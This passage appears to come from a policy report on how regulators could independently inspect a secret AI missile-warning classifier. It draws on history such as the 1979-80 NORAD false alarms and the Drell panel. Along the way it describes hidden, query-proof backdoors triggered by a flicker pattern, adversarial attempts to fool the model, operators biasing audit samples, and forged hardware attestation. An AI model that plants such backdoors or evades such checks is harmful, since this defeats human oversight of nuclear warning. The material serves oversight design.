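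Without failure reports, the regulator cannot see how the classifier behaves in service. The regulator should be suspicious of an empty log, because either the classifier is much better than it has to be or nobody is recording its failures. At 100 detections a day, a classifier that only just met its limit of one false alarm in 10,000 detections would produce about seven false alarms in two years, and the chance of it producing none is below one in 1,000.

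### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, calls AI inside government secrecy a "double black box". National security is a black box because outsiders cannot see what the government decides or why. An AI system is often another, because even the people who use it cannot see how it reached its answer. In *The Double Black Box*, a short Just Security summary of her 2025 book's argument, Deeks writes that the combination makes oversight harder and leaves officials unable to fully understand their own decisions. She does not assume that officials are dishonest or incompetent, but secrecy makes sloppiness and groupthink more likely and leaves fewer people in a position to object.

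Lawyers inside the agencies matter a great deal because courts rarely review national security operations. In an excerpt from the book, the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks explains that lawyers have more trouble finding out what an algorithm is weighing than what a human policymaker is weighing. Training data is also hard to trace, especially when a contractor chose it. Power therefore moves to the engineers, who build values into the system when they decide which outcomes to prioritise. For the launch classifier, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed launch. A president should make that decision, but it might look like a routine setting in a training script.

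Congress depends on the executive branch for its information. As a result, legislators may not know which incidents to investigate, because nobody has told them that AI was involved, as *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, points out. If a committee heard about a false warning only as a "sensor anomaly", no member would think to ask which version of the model was running.

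Courts have to wait for someone to sue, and then they usually defer to the executive. A lawsuit over the classifier would probably never begin, because people outside the warning centre would not know that a wrong label had put them at risk. An inspector general could start without a lawsuit, but would then have to work out who was at fault. Those at fault could include the engineer who picked the data, the contractor, the official who approved the system and the officer who believed the label. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability", because secrecy already makes it hard to trace who did what.

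The officials in charge may not see much more. Deeks cites the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created. The staff interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

To compensate, Deeks looks to people who know something about secret programmes or have something the government needs. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos 2026), a report on one of her lectures, lists foreign allies, executive branch lawyers, technology companies, and states and localities. Deeks also counts on whistleblowers, journalists and the public. She wants Congress to pass a law, modelled on the one for covert action, under which the president would sign off on high-risk uses. She also wants it to create a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. According to Patel, Deeks also proposes an expert oversight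 board and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. That ban would cover the classifier only if "command and control" includes warning.

Of these outsiders, Canada is the most promising for missile warning, because Canadian officers serve inside NORAD and a false alarm would affect Canada too. But those officers are bound by the same secrecy and could not publish what they found. US states have no authority over the system. Companies could refuse to sell a model for a use they thought unsafe, but Patel doubts they will restrain agencies they are urging to buy more AI. Deeks has also become more doubtful, saying at a September 2025 discussion of her book that technology companies seemed less interested in ethics than when she began writing it, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*.

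Patel's best criticism concerns the reporting laws. Rules for covert action assume separate, identifiable operations, but AI used in command and control may run continuously. The launch classifier would make 36,500 judgements a year, too many to report to a committee one by one. A workable law would have to specify which events to report, such as a new version of the model or a false alarm that the crew failed to catch. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate the information, and thinks the Pentagon's public explanations could be boilerplate.

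Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, raised a more basic objection at the same discussion. He questioned whether AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques intelligence agencies already use. He also said the Trump administration had made giving the president the intelligence he wants a condition of intelligence jobs, which would make the internal lawyers Deeks relies on ineffective. The history of missile warning partly supports his first objection, since outsiders struggled to understand the warning computers long before anyone proposed a neural network.

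### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Robert Gates, later defense secretary, writes that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. A later notice from the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the warning screens at 1,400.

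The simulated data on the screens came from software NORAD was testing on the same computers that handled live warnings. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Four months later, NORAD's commander privately told the head of the Air Force that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the mix-up.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending an attack message with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. Bomber crews started their engines. It happened again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because the duty officers soon saw that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no attack,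 the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

None of those clues would help much in spotting a mistake by the launch classifier. The satellite would show a real heat source, the event would look like a plausible launch, and every command post would receive the same label.

People inside the system had known about some of the underlying problems for years. NORAD staff had asked for a separate computer for testing before the 1979 alarm, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The public heard a milder account from sources who told the *New York Times* that the November warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, although Brzezinski had been awake and preparing to call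 the president. This reassurance had the opposite effect on the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who complained to Carter. According to the National Security Archive, reports that leaders had not been informed especially worried him.

The senators' investigation found that NORAD had no way to see what it was transmitting to the other command posts, a fault that should have been obvious. The senators also complained that slow federal purchasing rules guaranteed obsolete computers, and they wanted to exempt missile warning from them. A House committee chairman then asked GAO to check whether purchasing was to blame.

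GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the delay in upgrading NORAD's computers came after the contracts were signed, not during purchasing. It took this second outside review to show that the senators had proposed a remedy for the wrong problem. Purchasing had taken about 34 months, which was normal, but the whole upgrade was expected to take 155 months, compared with a typical 64. Eight contractors worked under four separate contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had also ordered NORAD to use a standard military computer that was not powerful enough, so NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements. GAO blamed the false alarms themselves on poor procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages.

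NORAD made the cheap repairs quickly. It got its separate test site for $16 million, and approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two. It also added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using attack messages to test the lines. The expensive repairs took much longer. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher 1985), testimony by the head of GAO, reported that false events had not stopped. The computers at NORAD and the other command posts could still reach different assessments from the same data, and about half of the differences the Air Force had recognised in 1980 remained. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987 but now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. When Congress asked for quarterly progress reports, officials replied that this was "a little much for us to do". In 1991 GAO found that the modernisation cost at least $360 million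 more than Congress had been told.

The public did not learn until 2012 that another false alert had occurred on 28 May 1980. The declassified records also show that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, and that Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

So Lederman has a point. The warning system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and even its own engineers could not fully explain what it had done. But its worst design fault was testing a communications line with a message that announced an attack, and auditors could find that by reading documents because the danger was obvious. No document would describe a classifier's tendency to misclassify sunlit cloud, so refusing auditors the model and its data hinders an independent check more than a refusal would have in 1981.

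### The Drell panel

Congress tried a different kind of outside review in 1990, when it asked three physicists with clearances to examine the safety of nuclear weapons. They were Sidney Drell of Stanford, Charles Townes of Berkeley, and John Foster, who was not entirely an outsider because he had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory.

Officials had raised concerns since 1974 about the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried while on alert beside the runway. An aircraft fire might scatter plutonium or even, conceivably, cause a nuclear explosion. Official reviews in 1985 and 1988 complained that safety problems were not being addressed, but the missile stayed on alert. In May 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told a Senate committee that it should be taken off alert, to the apparent surprise of the Defense and Energy departments. An Air Force spokesman insisted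 that the missile was "a safe weapon system", according to the Roanoke Times (1990). The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reports that Energy Department officials also assured the senators that all the weapons were now safe.

About two weeks later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert. A senior energy official had told the senators that the government was already moving toward doing so, so the publicity may only have sped up the decision. Still, 16 years of warnings inside the government had not led to it.

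The panel's December report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), revealed that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads than their designers had believed. Only about half the stockpile had modern protection against accidental arming, and only a quarter had explosives that resist fire and impact.

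The panel also questioned the W88 warhead on the Navy's new Trident II missile, because the warhead's ordinary explosive was close to a rocket stage whose fuel could detonate. The Navy could have used the safer explosive by accepting perhaps 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. In 1983 it had judged the safety gain too small to justify either reduction.

The physicists attributed the slow response partly to how the departments reviewed safety. Most members of the existing review groups reported to the service that used the weapon, so an officer who raised a problem might damage his own career. The panel proposed independent "red teams" that would look for dangers the designers had missed and have direct access to the two cabinet secretaries. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon's supporters would have to show it was safe. If the same rule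 applied to the launch classifier, a programme office that withheld its test data would weaken its own case.

Much of the improvement that followed came instead from retiring older weapons. In September 1991, as the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in nuclear weapons. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that once the older weapons had gone, only three missile warheads would fall short of modern safety standards. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* also gives retirements much of the credit for resolving the panel's concerns. One of the three warheads, the W88, is still in service with ordinary explosive.

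In an earlier assessment, Kidder, a Livermore physicist, took a milder view than the panel and called the nuclear safety record of American weapons perfect. He was right about the record, since no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. But 45 years without one is weak evidence for odds of one in a million, for the same reason that a few thousand tests without a failure cannot prove the classifier safe.

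### What has to stay secret

Officials who refuse a regulator's request often have good reasons. If a public report showed that the classifier missed launches under thick cloud, an attacker could wait for thick cloud before launching. It would be worse if an enemy obtained the model's weights, because they could test thousands of flame patterns on a copy and choose one that the model labelled "not a launch".

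Test results can also reveal a satellite's limits indirectly. Suppose the classifier detects 99% of flames at a brightness of 10 units, 90% at 5 units and 20% at 3. Anyone who saw those figures would know roughly how dim a missile has to be to escape detection. Error rates for each region could show where coverage is thin. A regulator should lose its access if it dismisses these risks.

But much of what programme offices withhold is less sensitive. Officials risk their careers if they release a secret, and hardly anyone gets into trouble for classifying too much. Stamping a whole slide is also quicker than working out which number on it needs protection. In 2012, the National Security Archive published a 1980 memo to President Carter about false alerts, and the Pentagon's reviewers had still cut most of it.

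Hart and Goldwater showed how much can safely be made public. During the Cold War, and within months of the alarms, they published the number of times that command posts had conferred about a warning. There were 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America in 1979, and 2,159 and 69 respectively in the first half of 1980. They put the more sensitive findings in a classified version, as the Drell panel did with its weapon-by-weapon assessments. More recently, Patel notes, the government has released edited opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, from which the public learned how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules.

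The executive order on classification requires the official who first classifies something to be able to describe the damage from releasing it. A regulator can therefore ask what an attacker could do with a fact that he could not do without it. For the launch classifier, the answers might look like this:

| Information | Use to an attacker | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Faintest flame the satellites can detect | Design a missile that stays below it | Secret |
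| Weights and training data | Rehearse ways to fool the model | Secret |
| Error rates by region or missile type | Find the gaps | Secret |
| A known fault | Exploit it | Secret at least until repaired |
| Highest error rates the regulator allows | Very little | Public |
| Yearly number of false alarms that got past the crew | Little, if published a year late | Public |
| Date of the last outside review, and number of findings still open | Little | Public |

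A newspaper or a senator could see from the public half of the table that the last review was four years ago, though nobody could use it to verify that the classifier works.

### Too few people with both clearance and expertise

Even if a programme office cooperates, independent checkers may have to wait months for security clearances. In 2026 the average Top Secret case took 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. The background investigation took 97 of those days, and the decision on whether to grant the clearance took 126. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, from the Performance Accountability Council, the government body that oversees vetting reform, gives a shorter time of 205 days for new Top Secret clearances, but leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

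The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* reports that background investigations are the fastest in more than a decade. But GAO found that the total time for new Top Secret clearances grew between 2022 and 2025. None of these figures is very reliable. GAO cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had recorded their processing times inaccurately.

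If the contractor updates the classifier every six months, a specialist who applies for a clearance on the day of one update will probably still be waiting when the next update goes into service. Once cleared, the specialist still needs separate approvals for intelligence compartments and special access programmes. A new inspector could easily be employed for a year without seeing the model.

There seems to be no public count of people who can evaluate a neural network and also hold the clearances needed to work on nuclear warning systems, but the number must be small. The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens, while more than half of the computer science doctorates from American universities go to people on temporary visas. AI companies also pay far more than the government. Cleared staff have to submit related writing for review before they publish it, which puts off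 researchers whose careers depend on publishing.

Many of the people who qualify already work for the contractors, laboratories and programme offices that build these systems. The Drell panel saw the same problem in weapon design, where nearly all the experts worked for a few contractors and government laboratories. Conflict-of-interest law limited experts who planned to return to their old jobs to advisory roles in government, and the panel wanted Congress to relax it. Doing so for a nuclear AI regulator could help it fill its posts faster, but some of its inspectors would then be judging companies they expected to rejoin.

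## Carrying out a check inside the secret system

Before certain nuclear software goes into service, the US Air Force requires a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, in which a team that had no part in writing the software searches it for errors and sabotage. The analysis gives independent checkers access to the inside of a secret nuclear program, and most of its rules for keeping them independent would also suit AI. But it does not cover the launch classifier, and parts of it would not work on a neural network.

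### The Air Force's cross-check

The Department of the Air Force describes the procedure in its 2020 manual on nuclear software, which it amended in August 2022. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other agencies spent three days in June 2025 rewriting the manual. The Air Force expected to publish a new edition later that year, so anyone relying on a particular rule should check whether it is still in force.

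Whether software needs a cross-check depends mainly on "critical signals". These are the commands that ready a weapon for use, such as arming or launching it, and the command that makes it safe again. Software needs the full analysis if it creates or validates one of these signals, if it could alter one, or if it shares memory with software that does any of these things. Software that protects a weapon without human involvement also needs the full analysis. Software that passes targeting data along inside an aircraft or missile gets a lighter analysis, which assumes that any defects are accidental. For less critical updates, the developer may retest its own work.

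The launch classifier needs none of these, since its labels are not critical signals. The manual also exempts aircraft mission-planning software, on the grounds that a person shows intent by entering the target data. This exemption makes sense if the person has chosen the target, but it also seems to cover a model that proposes the target for an officer to type in.

The programme office chooses the checkers, and the Air Force Safety Center must agree that they are independent. The checkers cannot belong to the same company or government organisation as the developers. If both teams are in government, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency. The developer cannot employ a former checker on the same programme for at least three years.

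The checkers read the source code and run the program on hardware equivalent to the real system's. They also rebuild the program from its source and compare the result, bit by bit, with the copy the developer delivered. If the two match, the Air Force received the program built from the code they read. They never show the developer their tests, and their fault reports should not reveal which test found the fault. If they suspect sabotage, they report it directly to the Safety Center.

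The main weakness is that the programme office still picks the checkers, even though its schedule depends on the result. Another is that the Safety Center, which is part of the Air Force, both writes the rules and judges compliance. When the rules were rewritten in 2025, the head of the Center's weapons safety division promised to help programme offices "without slowing you down". That is an odd promise for a certifier to make, though people who write rules should listen to those who have to follow them.

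### Adapting it to a learned model

Under the manual, source code should be intelligible and easy to audit, and a file of neural network weights is neither. A neural network in a nuclear-critical role would therefore need a formal exemption, and it probably should not get one. For a warning classifier, the checkers would need other ways to examine the network because they cannot read its weights.

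The people doing the check could start with the training data, by asking where each batch came from, who labelled it and what is missing. Some of the usual software checks would be useless. For example, testers look for unused code by confirming that their tests run every line, but a typical classifier runs the same lines for every input, so a single detection could run them all.

Rebuilding the model is harder too. Compiling the same source code twice can produce identical programs, but training a network twice usually produces different weights, because training involves random choices and graphics chips may add numbers in a different order. Developers can remove both sources of variation, but training then runs more slowly. If the launch classifier takes only a day or two to train, the regulator should require this so that the checkers can train it themselves from the audited data and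 compare the weights. Retraining a large language model would cost far too much, so the checkers could confirm only that the file in service matches the one delivered, not how the company made it.

Sabotage is the hardest problem. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. A saboteur could train the classifier to label a launch "not a launch" whenever the flame flickered in a particular pattern, and the classifier would still pass every ordinary test. The regulator would therefore have to control who has access to the training data and computers.

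The manual's rules on updates apply to AI much better. Nuclear software may not modify its own instructions, and by the same logic the classifier should not keep learning while in use. Nuclear-critical software also may not accept input from software whose developers release updates without an independent check. In missile warning, this rule would stop the classifier from relying on a cloud-removal tool that its maker updates every week without such a check.

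### Getting access and freezing the version

The regulator needs its access rights in law before it makes any requests. The Safety Board's disputes with the Energy Department suggest the law should be specific. It should explicitly grant access to an AI system's weights, training records, failure reports and the number of earlier test attempts, and let inspectors interview crews without a supervisor present. It should also set a deadline for each request. Only the secretary should be able to refuse, in writing and with a copy to the congressional committees. Programme offices would have to write the same rights into their contracts with companies. The law should also automatically add a few inspectors to the access list of any special access programme that feeds a covered system.

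Because clearances take so long, the regulator should keep a pool of people who already have them and draw a team from it for each check. For the classifier, the team might include two machine-learning specialists, a statistician, an infrared engineer and a former warning officer. They would work in a secure room at the operator's site and leave their notes there, in a safe that only the regulator can open.

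Next, the developer has to freeze the version that the team will inspect. The frozen copy must include the weights, the decision threshold, the crew's display and the software that cleans the data. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, changes the error rates even if the weights stay the same. The inspectors keep one sealed copy and test a second one.

AI agents are harder to freeze because they can keep memories and choose their own sources. According to Richard and colleagues, the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, which is meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. To freeze such a system, the developer would have to copy its memory, tools and the databases it can reach. Even then, the copy would show only how the system behaved when starting from its state on the day it was copied.

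Freezing one version does not stop the operator from using another. Suppose the contractor updates the classifier every six months and an inspection takes five months. The crew might use the inspected version for only a month, or never if the update arrived early. The Air Force manual allows only certified versions into service. The regulator should adopt the same rule, and its inspectors should return without warning to compare the file on the crew's machine with their sealed copy. The rule will annoy developers who have a better model ready, but they can run it silently alongside the approved one while they wait for certification.

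Once the version is frozen, the inspectors obtain the safety case. Before looking at the developers' scores, they should write down where they expect the classifier to fail and which results would lead them to reject it, because a bad result is much easier to excuse after they have seen it.

### Testing with data the developers have not seen

The inspectors need hidden detections for their own tests, of the same kind that the regulator uses to retest updates. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar service for civilian AI, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, grades models on exclusive data. For the launch classifier, the regulator could divert a random tenth of all satellite detections into a sealed store from the first day. If the satellites made 100 detections a day, the store would collect about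 3,650 a year.

The sealed tenth might include the only recorded flight of a new missile, which developers could not use until it was released. The regulator could release each year's sealed detections to the developers once they are no longer needed for tests.

Someone also has to label the hidden detections without relying on the classifier. If the labels come from crews who usually accept its answers, the test will mostly check the classifier against its own answers. Launch notices and radar records are better sources, though they will leave some cases unresolved.

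To keep the developers from training on the hidden set, the inspectors should follow the Air Force's practice of reporting the kind of fault, such as false alarms over snow, without revealing the detections. They should also limit how often a developer can resubmit, because a developer can learn something about the test even from a pass or a fail.

### What an unclassified stand-in can show

Most machine-learning researchers will never have access to the real classifier, but they could work on an unclassified stand-in. A government laboratory could build a model with a similar design and train it on public infrared images from weather satellites, some of which have captured rocket launches. University researchers could then try to fool the stand-in with sun glint, wildfires or altered images, and the inspectors would test the real classifier with whatever worked.

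The stand-in can reveal weaknesses to look for in the real classifier, but it cannot show that the classifier is safe. The two models would have different weights, sensors and training data, so researchers could infer almost nothing about the secret system from an error rate of one in 10,000 on public images. A mislabelled batch in the secret archive would not affect the stand-in. The researchers also could not learn whether the warning crew checks the classifier's labels, because no crew depends on the public model.

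Officials may object that a published method for fooling the stand-in could also fool the real classifier. They have a point, since tricks that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers publish their general findings but have them send any working attack to the regulator first.

### Checking the logs and the crew

The classifier's logs grow by 36,500 records a year. Suppose 1% of them contain a fault, such as a display that showed "not a launch" when the model's output was "missile launch". If the inspectors draw 300 records at random, the chance that none of them is faulty is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance hardly depends on the size of the archive. At ten minutes a record, one inspector would need about 50 hours to read the sample.

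This works only if the operator cannot influence which records the inspectors see. The table shows what happens to that 95% chance otherwise.

| What the operator does | Faulty share of the remaining records | Chance that the inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Provides every record | 1% | 95% |
| Withholds half of the faulty records | 0.5% | 78% |
| Withholds 90% of the faulty records | 0.1% | 26% |
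| Chooses the 300 records | 1% | Possibly zero |

The operator could spoil the sample without meaning to. If it leaves out one especially secret satellite and most of the faults involve that satellite, the effect is the same as hiding those faults on purpose.

The order of events therefore matters. The operator first hands over a complete list of record numbers, and the inspectors check its length against the satellites' own records. The inspectors make the random draw only after this check, and the operator has to produce the 300 chosen records the same day. The inspectors should count a missing record as faulty, because otherwise the easiest way for the operator to pass would be to lose records.

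A random sample is poor at finding rare faults. If only one record in 10,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. The inspectors should therefore also read every alarm, every case in which the crew overruled the classifier, and the detections that scored just below the threshold. If they overlook one in five of the faulty records they read, a 95% chance of finding a fault falls to about 91%.

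The inspectors should then watch several shifts, including a night shift, and interview crew members alone. They might ask an officer to talk through an alarm from the previous month and compare her account with the log. If she remembers checking the raw data but the log shows that she accepted the label after four seconds, either the log or the check is faulty. The inspectors should also watch the crew work for a few hours with the classifier switched off, preferably on a simulator.

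### Writing a report that people can use

A report normally takes the classification of its most secret paragraph. If one paragraph describes a compartmented satellite, the instructors who train warning crews may not be cleared to read the other 80 pages, including a finding that crews accept labels too quickly. The inspectors can avoid this by writing the main report at the lowest practical classification and putting the most sensitive details in a separate annex.

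They should write the public summary at the same time. For the classifier, it might read:

> Inspectors examined the version in service on 1 March. They requested 12 sets of records, and the programme office supplied 11. The inspectors made four findings, including one repeated from the previous year. The operator must resolve all four by September.

An attacker could do very little with this summary, but a senator could use it to ask about the missing records and the repeated finding. The operator should have perhaps 30 days to review the summary, and should be able to remove a fact only by explaining what harm publishing it would do. If a finding could tempt an adversary to attack before the operator has fixed the problem, the regulator could delay publication, but only up to a fixed date.

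Congress has already used a similar format. Basumallik and colleagues describe a section of the 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the system it covers and its expected duration. Secret details go in an annex.

Without a duty to summarise results, the public learns little from nuclear command tests. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the military is known to run simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year, but the performance figures are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system passes.

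### Choosing the checkers

No existing group is well suited to all of this work. The table compares the main candidates.

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cleared inspectors | Know the system's history | May come to depend on the operator | Running every check |
| Temporary panel, such as JASON | Outside reputation, fresh view | Meets briefly and forgets | Reviewing the inspectors every few years |
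| National laboratory | Cleared staff, secure computers | May have helped build the system | Technical tests |
| Government AI testing centre | Experience with many models | Little knowledge of missile warning | Tests of language models and agents |
| Cleared AI company staff | Know the model best | Judge their own product | Answering questions and reproducing faults |

**Permanent inspectors.** The Pentagon has long had standing safety groups for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Safety Studies and Reviews* (1996) describes one in each military department that periodically studied a weapon system, watched crews operate it and recommended changes. Permanent inspectors like these can notice when a fault from three years ago has returned.

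They also rely on the operator for desks, escorts and explanations. After a few years on site, they may start to see problems the way the operator does, even if nobody has behaved improperly. The regulator should rotate them about every three years and have a second team repeat a random tenth of their tests. It could also occasionally give them a copy of the model with a known defect, to see whether they find it.

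**JASON** is a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government on secret technical problems since 1960 and chooses its own new members. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' work on ageing plutonium and concluded that most types of warhead core should last at least 100 years. The government published that conclusion but kept the details of the weapons secret. A panel with JASON's reputation could reassure Congress about a check that the public cannot repeat, as the Drell panel did for warhead safety.

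But JASON does most of its work in summer studies, so it could not check every update. It also depends on government sponsors. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with the group, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) kept it going. The law that creates the regulator should guarantee a review by such a panel every few years, so that a displeased official cannot cancel the review.

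The Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories build satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so their staff would understand much of the classifier's data. They also work for the Energy Department, which gives them some independence from a Pentagon programme. Under the Department of Energy order on nuclear surety, the Energy and Defense Departments already share judgment and responsibility for the weapons, and they could do the same for warning systems.

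The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory check commercial AI models. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. However, the Pentagon would both sponsor the research centre and own the launch classifier it was checking. Lincoln Laboratory has also worked on air and missile defence since the 1950s, so it might have to judge its own earlier work. The regulator would have to check for such conflicts of interest each time.

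**Government AI testing centres.** The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced AI models for the government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

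This is the most useful recent development for a nuclear regulator, because it shows that companies will let government testers examine their models in secret. But the tests mostly concern what a model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network. They do not measure whether it leaves an important fact out of a warning summary. A version without safeguards also differs from the one a commander would use, so the regulator would have to test the commander's version separately.

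In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 moved part of this work further into secrecy. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Developers who take part may have to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. A nuclear regulator that wrote its own tests and graded them in secret would have the same problem.

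The programme is voluntary. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. NIST still listed new entries about Chinese models released in June and August, so the pause does not seem to have covered everything. But a testing centre that needs permission to publish cannot promise a public summary, so the nuclear regulator should have its own legal duty to issue one.

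Some cleared AI company employees already work with the weapons laboratories. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* describes a joint project, announced by Anthropic in August 2025, with the NNSA and the national laboratories on a tool to detect attempts to misuse AI for nuclear weapons. Government experts gave the company warning signs that its staff were allowed to see, and the company tested the tool on invented conversations. This let each side contribute without handing over its most sensitive data, but real users may ask questions that the invented conversations didn't cover.

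Company staff should take part in the check because they can explain in an hour a strange result that might take an inspector a month. But letting them decide whether the system passes would be worse than excluding them. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House investigation later found that some of those employees had failed to pass safety concerns on to the agency. For the launch classifier, company staff should help reproduce faults but should not see the hidden tests or grade the results.

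## Showing compliance without revealing secrets

Anyone who reads the public summary of an inspection has to trust the inspectors. A senator without access to the programme cannot check that the classifier the inspectors tested in March is the one the crew is using in July, and a foreign government cannot check anything. Cryptographers have found ways to confirm some facts about a file or a calculation without seeing either, and physicists have built a device that does much the same for warheads. For the launch classifier, these methods could show whether the crew is using the approved model, but they reveal much less about how well that model works.

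### A fingerprint of the approved model

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. If a developer changes one weight out of 25 million, the whole string changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same string. The string therefore works as a fingerprint for the file. The regulator could compute it when it approves a version of the classifier and share it with anyone, because nobody can recover the weights from the string.

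A plain hash is less safe for small secrets. An outsider who had the hash of the decision threshold alone could hash 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and so on until one matched. The owner can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the secret before hashing. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. It hides the contents and prevents the owner from later producing a different file that matches. The classifier should have separate commitments for its weights, threshold, display and data-cleaning software, so outsiders can see which part changed in an update.

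Comparing fingerprints is easy, but whether the result can be trusted depends on who computes the second one. An operator could compute it from a copy of the approved file while the crew's machine ran something else.

### Hardware that reports its own software

Attestation is meant to close that gap. It is a cryptographic statement by hardware about which software it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on NVIDIA's graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models. In outline:

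1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and issues certificates for it.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its own firmware and combines the result with the secret number to make a signing key.
3. The checker sends a new random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old report.
4. The chip returns a signed report of its measurements.
5. The checker follows a chain of five certificates back to the manufacturer, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones.

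A server also has an ordinary processor, which needs its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests a setup in which the checker verifies both reports, and the weights stay encrypted while the model runs so that the rest of the machine can't read them. But the signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch, so for the classifier, that software would have to include a small program that checks the fingerprint of the weights and loads them only if it matches.

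The method assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to certify properties of large models, excludes physical attacks such as swapping a graphics processor or inserting a device into the memory connection. A warning centre could do either, because it owns its machines. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used a device that cost under $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors, and some of the keys let them forge attestation reports. As a defence, *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding an organisation's endorsement of the machine, which helps only if the checker trusts that organisation. For the classifier, the regulator's inspectors could provide the endorsement by sealing the machine and examining the seals on each visit.

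Attestation would reliably catch a contractor who installed an unapproved update in a hurry, but probably not an operator with a good laboratory and a strong motive. Attestation reports also identify the firmware version, which would help an attacker look for known flaws. The regulator should keep the full reports and publish only whether they matched.

### Proving what a model did

A zero-knowledge proof proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the classifier, the statement might be that the committed model produced a score of 0.97 from a committed set of infrared measurements.

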